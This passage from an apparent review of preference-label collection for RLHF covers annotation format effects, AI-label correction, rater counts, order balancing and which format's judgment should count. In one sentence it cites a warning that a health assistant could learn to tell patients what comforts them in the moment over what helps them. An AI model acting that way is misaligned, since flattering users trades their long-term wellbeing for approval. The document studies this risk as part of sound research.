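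Xia and colleagues' method for correcting AI labels would cut the cost, because only a sample of the pairs would need labels in the realistic format. Research on AI labels gives a rough idea of how large that sample might need to be. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* cites Merlo and colleagues (2025), who estimated how well AI relevance judgments agreed with human ones after people had reviewed 6 to 16% of them. Correcting for speech might need a larger share, because its effect seems to vary from prompt to prompt.

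Repeated items provide the baseline that most format experiments lack. The small project that Ghafouri and colleagues costed would produce 500 repeats from five annotators. If 75% of the repeated answers match, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, or somewhat more because the answers come from only five people. That is precise enough to describe the dataset. An individual annotator's rate based on only 20 repeats would have an error of about 19 points, which is too much to decide whom to exclude. Ghafouri and colleagues say the minimum checking needed to improve the data is still unknown.

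Balancing the order of the two options takes almost no effort, and every project should do it. If people favour whichever answer comes second, balancing gives both answers that advantage equally often. This removes the systematic error but leaves a random one, which shrinks the gaps between scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order and also trained on a mirrored copy of every pair. Mirroring keeps the program from learning that position matters, but if a person chose a path because it came first, the mirrored label still marks the wrong path as preferred.

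Adding raters on close cases reduces noise, but slowly. If 60% of people prefer A, one rater picks A 60% of the time, a majority of five does so 68% of the time, and a majority of 11 does so 75% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 raters. The expense may be worthwhile for test data, where the developer needs to know which answer most people prefer. For training data, the money might be better spent on new pairs, because the formula already pools information across comparisons. Researchers have conflicting evidence on how much errors in close pairs matter. Adding raters also cannot remove a bias that the format gives to all of them.

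### Which format should count when two disagree

These remedies don't settle which answer a developer should use when people prefer A in one format and B in another. One view is that developers should use the answer from the most realistic format, because the label should predict how people will react when they meet the system. For example, online viewers of the robot at the door overestimated how readily they would help it, so a designer would do better to rely on what passers-by did.

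But people's reactions in a realistic setting may be a poor guide to what is good for them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. A realistic setting can also contain several viewpoints. The pedestrian beside a delivery robot, another across the street and the customer waiting for the parcel may want different things from the same trip.

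Another view is that the best-informed judgment should count most. *FARPLS* interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm, and participants said they would consider its power use and grip force if they had that information. One participant at first thought it essential that the arm not knock a can over, because it might then fail to pick the can up. The participant gave the fault less weight after seeing the arm pick up a fallen can, so the earlier judgments had depended on a false belief about what the robot could do.

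Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that such beliefs play a key part in people's preferences, and ask which beliefs annotators ought to hold. In the driving game, for example, regret assumes that the vehicle will drive perfectly after the path ends, but someone who expects it to blunder may prefer a longer path that stays well away from the sheep. That path is the better choice for a clumsy vehicle but an unnecessary detour for a skilled one, and the same vehicle may change from clumsy to skilled during training.

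Giving people more information also means choosing what to show them. *FARPLS* highlights features that are far from average, which may draw attention to something unusual but unimportant. Its users also took significantly longer to label each pair. Ordinary users who never see the power readings may find a system trained on labels informed by those readings worse than one trained on labels based on video alone.

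A third view is that the answer a person still holds after reflection should count most. Most of the students questioned about their inconsistent bets in 1971 revised an answer, and the revised answers arguably reflect what they wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect a genuine preference to survive repeated questioning. However, people can invent good reasons for a choice they never made, as the swapped answers showed, so reflection may strengthen an accidental preference. Reflection is also slow and does not always resolve the inconsistency, since some of the students kept both answers.

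Coyne's roles settle part of the dispute. A developer needs users' reactions in a realistic setting to predict their satisfaction, but needs informed judges to find factual errors. If the public is to decide how self-driving cars should treat pedestrians, there is a good case for giving its representatives time to deliberate. Coyne recommends collecting feedback on each quality separately, with a method suited to it. For a voice assistant, listeners could judge whether an answer is easy to follow, while experts check the transcript for accuracy.

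Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also see a use for answers that conflict because the questions differ. A person can prefer winning a lottery to losing when asked about the outcome, and still call buying the ticket a mistake when asked about the decision. A system could learn from both judgments if the developer recorded which question each person answered. The developer of the voice assistant would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for an answer that listeners can follow.
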